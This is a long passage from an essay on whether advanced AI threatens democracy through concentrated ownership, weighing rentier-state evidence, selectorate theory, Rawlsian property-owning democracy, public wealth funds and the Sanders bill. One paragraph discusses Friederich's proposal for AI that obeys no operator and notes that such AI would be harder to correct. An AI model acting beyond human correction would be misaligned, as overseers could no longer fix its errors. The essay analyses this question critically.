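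If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, premise 5 is false as a general claim. Democracy as they describe it is close to what Rawls called a modus vivendi, and it can last as long as each side has something to fear from the other. But advanced AI could make the premise true. If it left citizens unable to threaten anyone, owners would have little selfish reason to respect an election, and liberal institutions would last only if powerful people were willing to respect them anyway. The support of owners, officials and engineers would then matter most, whereas premise 4 is mainly about the ordinary citizens whom the institutions treat unfairly.

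### Governments that can live without taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence without a revolt or a coup. It argues that people keep governments and markets roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, boycott and strike. They also do so without trying, because governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and so have reasons to keep them educated, healthy and fairly content.

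AI could remove these reasons one by one. Kulveit and colleagues write that states which live mainly on taxes from AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Elections might continue, but officials would lose less by ignoring the public. Companies that replace their workers could also spend the money they save on lobbying and advertising to defend the laws that let them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues think that owners could eventually lose control too, because firms that insist on human decisions would fall behind firms that let AI decide.

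*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is fair, since people losing influence might use what they had left to slow the technology down. The votes against data centres in 2026 were a small step in that direction.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to a rentier state, whose government lives on income from abroad, usually from oil. A government that depends on income tax needs people to earn money, report it and pay tax on it, and they tend to want a say in return. A government with oil wells can leave its citizens untaxed and use the oil money to keep the army and leading families loyal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that supposedly afflicts oil producers.

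Researchers have argued for decades about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He found some evidence that oil-rich governments used low taxes and generous spending to relieve pressure for democracy, and that they spent more on their security forces.

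Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, because comparing countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark, which differ in many ways besides oil, can't isolate oil's effect. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

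Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They found that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began keeping most of the profits. If that is correct, oil harms democracy mainly when the money goes straight to the government. A country where private companies own AI and pay tax on it would then be in a different position from one where the state owns it.

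Norway is the usual counterexample. It taxes oil profits at 78%, and the state owns most of the country's largest oil company. Its oil fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or some $350,000 for each inhabitant. Yet Norway remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had universal suffrage long before it struck oil in 1969, so its experience suggests that an established democracy can stay democratic while receiving an enormous income that few people work to produce. But Norwegians still have jobs, ordinary taxes pay for most public spending, and the police and army are made up of Norwegians, so the case doesn't show whether a government would listen to people it didn't need.

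### Would voters simply tax the owners?

Goldstein and Salib reply to Kulveit and colleagues that voters do not want to starve, so if AI displaced most workers, most of the electorate would demand redistribution, not just a small, poor minority. They add that redistribution would make ordinary people the main customers of the AI economy, so firms would still have to produce what people wanted.

Goldstein and Salib then reject the comparison with rentier states. Hazem Beblawi, the economist whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, was writing about income from abroad that a few people could collect, and he held that domestic income, however large, was not enough to make a rentier state. A Gulf government owns its oil, whereas a government that taxes private AI companies depends on their owners to keep producing and paying taxes. The owners could refuse to do either, much as workers can strike.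 Goldstein and Salib add that ownership depends partly on tax policy. If ordinary people received large payments, they would own more of the AI, and the government would again depend on a broad group of citizens.

They also argue that governments would respond to voters even if ownership stayed narrow. They rely on selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, which holds that democratic leaders provide public goods because bribing a majority is too expensive. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend in a country of 1,000 voters. A dictator who needs ten supporters can give each of them $10 million. A president who needs 501 can give each only about $200,000, and would do better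 to spend the money on hospitals worth $500,000 to every resident.

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 voters own all the AI and together receive $900 million a year, while the other 990 earn about $101,000 each. A candidate who promises to take half the owners' income and share it among everyone else can offer each of the 990 about $455,000 a year, at the risk of losing ten votes. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if one private company owned all AI labour, politicians could easily expropriate it or regulate it heavily. This would slow growth, but they expect the arrangement to be stable as long as a small minority of voters produces most of the wealth. They point out that liberal societies already tax their highest earners at high rates.

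This reply is strong against predictions of mass poverty in a working democracy but weaker against premise 2. A government that depends on AI owners to keep producing does depend on some of its citizens, but if ownership is narrow, those citizens are the ten owners. They could agree to stop production more easily than millions of workers could organise a general strike. Redistribution will spread ownership only if voters can first enact it despite any opposition from the existing owners.

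The calculation about votes also assumes that the candidate can stand for office, reach the voters and keep the promise. Suppose the owners already finance the parties and run the AI systems that people use to follow politics. The tax would cost them $450 million a year, so they would gain by spending almost that much every year to prevent it. They could stop it by succeeding at just one stage, whether the nomination, the campaign, the legislature or the courts. Hiding the proposal altogether would still be difficult, because people notice an offer worth more than four times their income.

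A bargain seems more likely, in which the owners accept a candidate who offers each of the other voters $200,000 and does not change who controls AI. The owners keep about $700 million, and the other voters are nearly three times as rich as before. The leader has paid off a majority, as selectorate theory predicts, but the result is Hadshar's scenario, in which elections decide little more than the size of the payment.

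The simple calculation also makes taxing the rich look easier than it is. Billionaires are a tiny minority in California, yet the wealth tax on the state's ballot was trailing in the count in November 2026. Californians may have feared that billionaires would leave, and the calculation omits the power that owners get from being able to leave.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is far more pessimistic than this. It cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi's remark that American voters "were powerless against owners" despite universal suffrage, and calls it delusional to expect today's democracies to restrain AI companies. This view is hard to reconcile with the income tax, the welfare state or the break-up of Standard Oil. It would also be of doubtful help to the argument from reciprocity, because if owners have been in charge all along, liberal institutions have survived their rule for more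 than a century.

### A state that is too weak or too strong

Expropriation would also be dangerous, because a government that seized the AI company would own the source of its income, as Gulf governments own their oil, and would need its citizens less.

In a later book, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep pace with each other. They call a state that is too strong a "despotic Leviathan", after Hobbes's name for the sovereign. Where the state is too weak, which they call an "absent Leviathan", people are at the mercy of whoever is strongest locally.

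*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) argues that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments could use it for surveillance and control on an unprecedented scale, or private groups with powerful AI could become so capable that the state lost its authority over them. The paper examines these risks in the decisions of individual officials, the structure of government agencies, and elections. For example, a benefits officer can now overlook a late form because she knows the family is in trouble. If software takes over her job, that discretion passes to whoever writes the software's rules.

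Concentrated private ownership seems to threaten liberty by weakening the state, but the obvious remedies strengthen the state, as with the export controls that the American government used against Anthropic in June 2026. The idea of a corridor helps people notice such trade-offs, but it is less useful for prediction because nobody can measure how wide the corridor is or how close a country is to the edge.

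### A loop between inequality and weak democracy

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, argue that inequality and weak democracy can make each other worse. Inequality gives the rich more influence and encourages corruption, populism and public discontent. A democracy weakened in these ways is less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality grows further. They think this could happen quickly after a large shock, such as AI displacing many workers at once, and could leave a country with much larger income gaps and a public with little voice. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, similarly fear that AI will concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left.

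In an earlier article, *AI’s Economic Peril* (2023), Bell and Korinek write of "multiplier effects", and a little arithmetic shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose AI raises inequality by 4 points on some scale, and each extra point damages democracy enough to add a further k points. The total increase is

4 + 4k + 4k² + … = 4 / (1 − k)

Inequality ends up 8 points higher if k is 0.5 and 40 points higher if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, inequality keeps rising until something outside the loop stops it. A modest shock that is harmless in a country with a low k could therefore be ruinous in one with a high k.

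But k could also be negative, because higher inequality may lead voters to elect governments that tax the rich more. With k at −0.5, this correction shrinks the original 4 points to about 2.7. This is roughly what Goldstein and Salib expect, so much of their disagreement with Bell and Korinek is about whether k is positive or negative. It is probably negative while elections work well and positive once owners can block the correction, which would make the timing of reform very important.

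### What has happened in unequal democracies

The best evidence about the first half of this loop comes from *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes 2024), which covers 92 countries between 1995 and 2020. It counts a democracy as eroding if, according to expert ratings, an elected government weakened both the checks on it from courts and legislatures and the checks from voters, journalists and civil society. It identifies 23 such episodes in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

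Rau and Stokes measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has it all. They used incomes after taxes and benefits. A country as equal as Sweden, with a Gini of 26.4, had a predicted 4% chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year. For the United States, at 38.4, the chance was 8.4%, and for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, it was 31%. (The chance that erosion *begins* in a given year is much smaller, since each period lasts so long.)

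The link between inequality and democratic erosion held in more than 100 versions of the analysis, with different measures of inequality and different lists of eroding countries. It also held when Rau and Stokes controlled for political polarisation, national income and the fixed characteristics of each country. Old democracies were no safer from erosion than young ones, although age had protected democracies well against military coups. Schechtl (2025) nevertheless calls research on this question inconclusive, partly because most studies compare countries and look at income, while fears about oligarchy are mainly about wealth. Rau and Stokes partly meet this objection because they also tested wealth, and the share held by the richest 1% predicted erosion slightly better than any other measure. Still, researchers cannot assign inequality to countries at random, so something else that changes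 with it could explain some of the link.

The way these democracies eroded doesn't fit premise 2 very well. Elected leaders eroded them, including Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and Rau and Stokes think such leaders benefit from resentment of elites. Some of these leaders, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia, then made incomes more equal. This looks more like premises 4 and 5, in which people who feel cheated stop defending courts and legislatures. Research on technology is consistent with this. Acemoglu and colleagues quote a review of studies from the United States and Western Europe, whose most consistent finding is that people who lose out from new technology "turn against the political status quo".

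Advanced AI could also raise inequality far above the range in these data. In the earlier example, where the richest 1% receive 78% of all income, the pre-tax Gini coefficient is at least 77. Rau and Stokes's simplest formula would put the chance of erosion in such a country above one half, but that estimate is unreliable because no democracy has ever been that unequal.

A quiet oligarchy might not appear in such data. In the earlier example, ten families own all the AI and pay every adult 100,000 a year. If the families keep a quarter of national income and everyone else shares the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 25, lower than Sweden's. The richest 1%'s share would show the families' wealth, but democracy ratings might not show their power. The experts who supply these ratings look for censored newspapers, purged judges and intimidated voters. The families don't need any of these,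 because parties drop bills the families dislike before parliament votes.

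## Ways of distributing AI and its returns, tested against reciprocity and stability

One group can receive a company's income while another controls its decisions, as at Anthropic. Proposals for distributing AI differ mainly in whether they would spread the income, the control or both. The table compares five arrangements, assuming that premises 1 and 2 hold when nobody regulates ownership.

| Arrangement | Who receives the income | Who decides | Fair value of the political liberties | Willing support |
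|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated private ownership | AI owners | AI owners | Fails | Weak, unless wages hold up |
| Private ownership with taxes and transfers | AI owners, who pay part of it in tax | AI owners | Fails unless the law keeps wealth out of politics | Possible, if payments are secure |
| Property-owning democracy | All citizens, as owners | Whoever votes the citizens' shares | Good while ownership stays widespread | Likely |
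| Public ownership | The public | A government or public board | Good only if citizens control the board | Likely, unless rulers abuse it |
| Wide access to models and computing power | Users and the owners of chips | Users, within the chip owners' limits | Better, but not secure | Helps |

### Private ownership, with and without redistribution

Under unregulated private ownership, AI companies sell access for whatever customers will pay, shareholders keep the profits, and whoever has voting control decides what to build. Citizens might willingly support this arrangement if their wages rose and the owners stayed out of politics, but neither will happen if premises 1 and 2 are true.

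The second arrangement leaves the owners in charge but taxes them to pay for benefits. Part of OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, dated 6 April (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), fits this model. According to The Decoder, the paper's proposals include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. OpenAI's web page of the same title (2026), which presents the paper, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

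A voluntary version is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits they later make. In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) expects this to remain an empty promise, because companies such as OpenAI have already backed away from their more idealistic plans. A tax is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

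Suppose ten families own all the AI, and a tax on them pays every adult 100,000 a year. Nobody is poor or depends on the families' generosity, but the families still decide what to build, where to build it and whom to serve.

### Why Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls compared five economic systems. He rejected laissez-faire capitalism because it secures only formal equality, and state socialism with a planned economy because it violates basic liberties, including the free choice of occupation. He also rejected welfare-state capitalism, which surprised readers who had thought he was its leading defender.

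His main complaint was that welfare-state capitalism lets a small group own most productive capital and so control the economy and much of politics. He also said it has no principle of reciprocity to regulate inequality. Once everyone has a decent minimum, a welfare state sets no further limit on how much the richest receive. In the earlier table of four economies, economy D, where the poorest group has 20,000, would meet a welfare state's minimum of 15,000, even though the same group would have 30,000 in economy C.

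Rawls was willing to endorse two systems: property-owning democracy, which spreads private capital widely, and liberal socialism, which puts firms under public or worker ownership but keeps markets, free elections and the free choice of jobs. In Williamson and O'Neill's summary, a property-owning democracy has at least three features: widespread ownership of capital, heavy taxes on large inheritances and gifts, and safeguards against the influence of wealth on politics. Rawls borrowed the design of his inheritance tax from the economist James Meade. The rate depends on how much a person has already received, so a founder's grandson would pay a higher rate on the third block of shares he inherited than on the first.

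Rawls thought either property-owning democracy or liberal socialism could satisfy his principles, so he didn't choose between them. He thought each country should choose based on its history and traditions. His list of basic liberties includes a right to personal property, but not a right to own the means of production or to share in controlling them. The United States, with its weak socialist tradition, would probably choose property-owning democracy.

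Advanced AI creates a problem for that choice. Rawls wanted to spread "assets and human capital", where human capital meant education and trained skills. If AI does most cognitive work better than people, skills lose much of their market value, and citizens' independence depends almost entirely on owning shares, land and computing power.

### Capital accounts for everyone

Predistribution means giving people income-producing resources in advance, so there is less inequality to correct later. Huang and Manning defend it in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* as a practical form of Rawls's ideal, though they wrongly say that he ranked property-owning democracy above every form of socialism. Their historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, housing and business loans. Huang and Manning worry that if governments wait until AI has displaced workers,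 AI's owners may be too powerful to tax.

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels propose giving every citizen an investment account or a stake in a wealth fund. The richest 10% of Americans owned 93% of the country's shares in 2024. Berggruen and Gardels argue that a basic income would not change this, because it would give people money to spend but no assets that grow.

Berggruen and Gardels's best example is Australia, where compulsory pension saving has built up about $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But the contributions come from employers and employees, so the method stops working when there are few jobs. Berggruen and Gardels therefore suggest other sources, such as a "data dividend" from companies that profit from the public's data. A study for their institute estimated that a 1% tax on revenue from such data in California would have raised $434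 million a year on 2021 figures, or about $14 for each adult in the state, though AI has enlarged the tax base since then.

A US law of July 2025 created Trump Accounts, in which the government deposits $1,000 for each eligible child and invests it in American shares until the child turns 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. At an annual return of 7%, the government's deposit alone would grow to about $3,400. If the family also added the full $5,000 every year, the account would hold about $173,000, or 51 times as much. Universal accounts can therefore widen inequality unless the government limits private additions or gives poorer children more.

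These children will own a small stake in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that eight technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a $1,000 account that tracks the index has more than $400 invested in them. The account gives the child little say in those companies, because index funds normally vote the shares on their investors' behalf.

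Widespread ownership may also not last. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with the most valuable firms. A government could forbid citizens to sell their AI shares, but then they couldn't use the shares to buy a house or start a business, and the shares would feel more like a pension than property.

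Shares differ from transfers mainly in the security and standing they give citizens. If the state taxed half of a company's profits and divided the money equally, citizens would receive about as much as they would from owning half the company through non-voting shares. But a legislature can cut a benefit in its next budget, whereas taking shares from millions of citizens would look like theft and might require compensation. Furendal adds that people often see taxation as expropriation but accept that owners are entitled to dividends. A displaced worker who receives a dividend is collecting a return on her own property, which probably does more for her self-respect than a benefit does.

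This security depends on citizens owning the shares themselves. Alaska has a public fund that invests oil money and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. The fund belonged to the public, but no resident owned a share of it that she could defend in court.

### What a public fund would pay

OpenAI's paper also calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but it doesn't specify how to finance the fund. According to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain valuation could hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 28.

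*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI is in early talks on a much smaller transfer. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes in AI companies, and according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials considered putting AI shares into Trump Accounts or a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details by July 2026.

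The boldest plan is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, payable in shares. Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic, for example, would shrink to 7.3%. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies or shareholders might challenge it in court.

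The United States has about 270 million adults, so the yearly payment per adult would be

$7 trillion × 0.05 / 270 million ≈ $1,300

The senator's office puts the figure at just over $1,000 because it also counts children. The same formula gives much smaller amounts for more modest plans.

| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $12 |
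| Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $255 |
| Half of all the companies the Sanders bill covers | $7 trillion | $1,300 |

Even the largest payment wouldn't replace a salary, but the payments would rise in the circumstances that premise 1 describes. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, capital receives 87% of national income, so a fund that owned half of all capital would receive over 43% of that income. If AI disappoints, the payments stay small, but most people keep their jobs. Unlike a fixed payment, a stake in AI is therefore a form of insurance against losing work to AI.

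The 5% payout could erode the public's control. If a fast-growing company paid no cash dividend, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year. After ten years the public's stake would have fallen from half to 30%, along with its share of the votes. Under Altman's levy, the fund would receive new shares as it sold old ones, so its stake would level off at about a third. To keep lasting control, the fund would have to make lower payments, at least until the companies distribute their profits.

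### Public ownership and the power to decide

In *John Rawls: Reticent Socialist* (2017), William Edmundson argues that Rawls should have chosen liberal socialism, because the fair value of the political liberties requires public ownership of the means of production. His argument concerns assets whose ownership itself confers political power, and he doesn't object to private shops or houses. If the owner of such an asset can influence a government merely by deciding where to invest, no limit on campaign donations will give other citizens an equal chance of influence, so Edmundson concludes that these assets should be public.

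A large share of a country's computing capacity probably confers this kind of power, but a laptop or a copy of an open-weight model that anyone can download doesn't. The weights of a leading closed model are harder to classify, because competitors usually catch up within months. Edmundson's argument would therefore apply more strongly to data centres than to models, unless one company's lead became permanent.

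A defender of property-owning democracy can reply that dispersing ownership removes the same power. If 270 million people own equal parts of the data centres, none of them can threaten a finance minister. But the managers running the data centres would answer to 270 million inattentive shareholders, and could have a good deal of freedom. Successful investors will also keep accumulating shares, so the government has to keep redistributing them, which it wouldn't have to do under public ownership.

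Furendal examines four arguments for collective ownership. One concerns training data. He describes the text and images on the internet as a digital commons that companies have enclosed, much as landowners once enclosed common fields, and concludes that the public deserves compensation. Sanders similarly says that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge. But the public could be compensated with a basic income, so this argument doesn't show that it should own the companies. A second argument, that automation undermines the tax base of the welfare state, has the same limitation.

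His other two arguments concern democracy. He observes that voters can only react to decisions made inside AI companies, or try to limit them, and that executives' good intentions don't replace a mandate from the people affected. He also argues that redistribution leaves the companies' structural power in place. If a government took 90% of AI profits in tax and shared the money equally, the companies could still choose which country gets the next data centre, and legislators would still drop bills that might drive it away. Furendal thinks only a change of ownership addresses this, because companies that become too powerful could undermine any regulation.

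His diagnosis seems right, since the threat comes from what owners may decide and not from how much they keep. His remedy is less certain, because a legislature too weak to regulate AI companies is probably too weak to nationalise them. Collective ownership therefore has the same timing problem as every other reform. It would also have to include voting rights. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares, for example, would carry only about a quarter of the votes on most matters, because of the founders' special share. The Sanders bill allows for this by giving the government voting rights and board seats along with the stock.

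Furendal lists many possible forms. Governments could fund a public laboratory on the scale of CERN, the European physics centre, or offer prizes for AI that anyone may use. They could run a public alternative to commercial assistants, encourage companies to give shares to their workers, or nationalise the companies. Worker ownership seems the least promising of these for advanced AI, because a company might then belong to just its few thousand employees, most of them already well paid.

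### When the state is the owner

The obvious danger of public ownership is that the government could gain the power that ten families would otherwise hold. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This is better than giving the votes to a minister, but a president whose party controlled Congress could still fill the commission with allies. The president would then have influence over the army, the regulators and the country's most powerful AI.

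Recent American experience gives some support to this worry. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, and Sandler writes in *State Capitalism in America* that the departments concerned promised to use state power to make their investments more valuable. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow. The next administration would inherit the shares, and progressives are already considering how to use them for their own goals, according to Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026).

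Citizens would face the same conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced the value of the $7 trillion fund by 10%, each adult would lose about $130 a year. Voters might accept that, but AI companies would have a new argument against every rule. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want public stakes as insurance against regulation and competition. A stake could still benefit the public, but this motive is a reason to be suspicious of small stakes without votes, which would give the government an interest in the companies' profits without any control over the companies.

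Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits depend mainly on who votes the shares. A law could divide the shares among several funds with separately chosen boards, or let citizens assign their votes to an organisation they trust. Norway's more cautious oil fund invests only abroad and may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in a company, so it provides income without control. The senator's office cites Norway as a precedent for a bill that would create something very different.

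The philosopher Simon Friederich rejects the assumption that AI must obey an owner. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies in the transition to artificial general intelligence* (2023), he argues that systems which always try to do what their operators want would give those operators so much power that someone would eventually abuse it catastrophically. This applies to public operators as much as to private ones. He suggests that democracies should let AI systems develop as a social project over generations, so that they exist alongside people without carrying out any particular person's will.

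An AI that answered to nobody in particular would address the problem of obedience, which the other arrangements leave in place. It would be useless to a plotter, and ten families who owned its data centres would have only the income. But it would also be harder to correct if its judgement were bad, and the people who first shaped it might have more influence than any shareholder. A less radical version would require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could change or redirect the most capable systems. That would keep people in charge, but decisions would be slow, and companies under pressure from competitors would resist it.

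### Access to models and computing power

The last arrangement would spread the use of AI. Developers could publish their models' weights, or a government could give each citizen an allowance of computing time, which Altman has called "universal basic compute". As Berggruen and Gardels describe it, people could use, sell or donate their portion of a powerful AI. Huang and Manning suggest treating computing power as a public utility, with basic allocations for citizens and organisations.

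If people can sell their allowance of computing power, most will probably do so, because a company with a profitable use for it will pay more than it is worth to them. The allowance then becomes another kind of dividend. If they cannot sell it, those with good ideas benefit and others waste theirs. Either way, the state has to obtain the computing power by buying it from chip owners, taxing them or building its own capacity.

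Access protects independence in ways that money doesn't. A newspaper with its own copy of a model needn't fear punishment by its supplier, and a citizens' group could have a proposed law analysed as thoroughly as a lobbyist can. Access therefore helps secure the fair value of the political liberties, but a minimum for everyone doesn't limit how much those at the top can have. Suppose 1,000 citizens each have one unit of computing power for political purposes and one owner has 9,000. The citizens together have 10% of the total, and doubling their allowance would raise that only to about 18%.

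Citizens might also have worse systems than the owners. According to OpenAI's paper, some systems may need controls for safety, and broad participation should depend on access to useful AI, not the most powerful. This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but it would leave the best systems with their owners. Wide access therefore works better as a supplement to shared ownership than as a replacement.

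### Property rights and economic liberty

The American philosopher Robert Nozick would reject every arrangement except the first. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings fairly and exchanged them freely, however unequal the result. Suppose a million fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends up with $250,000, and nobody has a complaint, since each fan chose to pay. An AI owner can likewise argue that customers chose to pay for their subscriptions, and that a 50% tax on stock would take wealth that came from those voluntary payments.

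Nozick's one limit is that nobody may acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if it had remained free to use. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes. But a researcher who invents a medicine from easily available materials may refuse to sell it, because others are no worse off than if he had never invented it. Model weights are more like the medicine, but the land and electricity that data centres use are more like the water hole, so even on Nozick's view the public may have a claim to part of the returns.

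Furendal considers a similar objection to his digital commons. Copying data doesn't use them up, so an AI developer resembles someone who builds a power station on a stream and lets the water flow on to the next builder. He replies that the first companies had a unique opportunity, because the internet is filling with machine-made text and good human data will never be so cheap again. This reply is weaker now that later entrants have stayed within months of the leaders, which would be surprising if the first companies had taken the only good data.

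A better reply starts from O'Neill's point that the law defines what ownership includes. Citizens may therefore ask for property rules they can reasonably accept. Nozick would say that this argument confuses the state protecting a right with the state creating it. AI greatly raises the stakes of this deep disagreement but otherwise changes little about it.

John Tomasi is a more troublesome critic for Rawlsians because he shares many of their aims. In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), he argues that running a business, owning productive property and deciding how to work are basic liberties because people use them, as they use free speech, to shape their own lives. One of his examples is a woman who opens her own dog-grooming shop. He accepts a social minimum, but thinks a state fails to respect its citizens if it makes them comfortable while taking over their economic choices.

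Tomasi's argument is strong against a government that nationalises a dog-grooming business. It is a weaker defence of someone who owns a tenth of a nation's computing power, since she could shape her own life with far less, and her choices limit how millions of others can shape theirs. It may favour wide ownership and access, because someone with their own capital and AI tools has more economic liberty than someone living on benefits. It also counts against relying only on dividends from a central fund, which give citizens money but no decisions to make.

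### Would shared ownership slow innovation?

Analysts interviewed by The Center Square said that the Sanders bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. Suppose an investor can put 100 into a new AI company and expects to get back 150. If she knows that the government will take half the stock, she expects only 75 and won't invest. A one-time tax on existing companies shouldn't affect her, but she may doubt that it will happen only once. She will still invest if she thinks the chance of a second tax is below two-thirds, because at two-thirds she expects to get back exactly 100.

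Altman's annual levy is more predictable but harder to escape. Over ten years it would leave the investor with about 116, so she would still invest. A less promising project that returned 120 would leave her with 93, so she would not invest in it. Under the one-time tax, she would back that project if she thought the chance of a repeat was below a third. Which tax does less damage therefore depends largely on whether investors trust the government not to repeat the one-time tax.

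Furendal answers the general objection in three ways. Private AI research already depends on publicly funded science. Many engineers want to advance knowledge as well as earn money, so a large public project might attract them. And citizens may reasonably choose slower progress. In the second answer, Furendal underestimates what such a project would cost. The Congressional Research Service puts AI-related investment in the United States in 2026 at close to $600 billion, more than the entire Apollo programme cost after adjusting for inflation. A public fund that holds shares in private companies avoids this problem because private investors still pay for most of the research.

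Rawls would add that faster growth can't justify unequal political liberty. Some people will find that too strict, particularly if the growth would bring cures for common diseases. Their objection is strongest against full nationalisation and much weaker against a gradual levy, which might barely slow progress.

### Countries whose AI belongs to foreigners

All these arrangements are easier for a country where AI companies have their headquarters. The Sanders bill would pay people in America. A Portuguese accountant who lost her job to an American model would receive nothing from the fund, though her former employer's fees would help finance it. Huang and Manning warn that poorer countries could become permanently dependent, economically and politically.

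Portugal can't transfer half of OpenAI to its citizens. It could tax what foreign AI companies earn from Portuguese customers, although they might raise their prices or threaten to withdraw. It could buy shares, as Norway does, which would give it income but hardly any control. It could also build its own data centres and run open-weight models on them. This would cost more than buying the best service from abroad, but it would give Portuguese voters power over the AI they relied on.

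Britain made a small start on this in 2026, when its government launched a £500 million fund (about $675 million) to support domestic AI companies and reduce dependence on foreign ones. That would buy about 0.05% of OpenAI. Small countries could pool their resources, and several European governments are already interested in a shared laboratory modelled on CERN. Huang and Manning also propose that developers charge less in poorer regions and that leading states help finance computing facilities elsewhere. Both measures would widen access, but the foreign companies and governments could later withdraw them.

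Rawls applied his two principles within a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he held that rich countries owe poor ones assistance until they can support decent institutions, but not a continuing share of their wealth. Portugal already has such institutions, so on this view the Portuguese accountant has no claim on the American fund. She does have a claim on her own government, which must secure the fair value of her political liberties. If foreign companies can influence Portuguese law by threatening to withdraw their systems, her government owes it to her to reduce Portugal's dependence on those systems, even if it cannot change who owns the companies.
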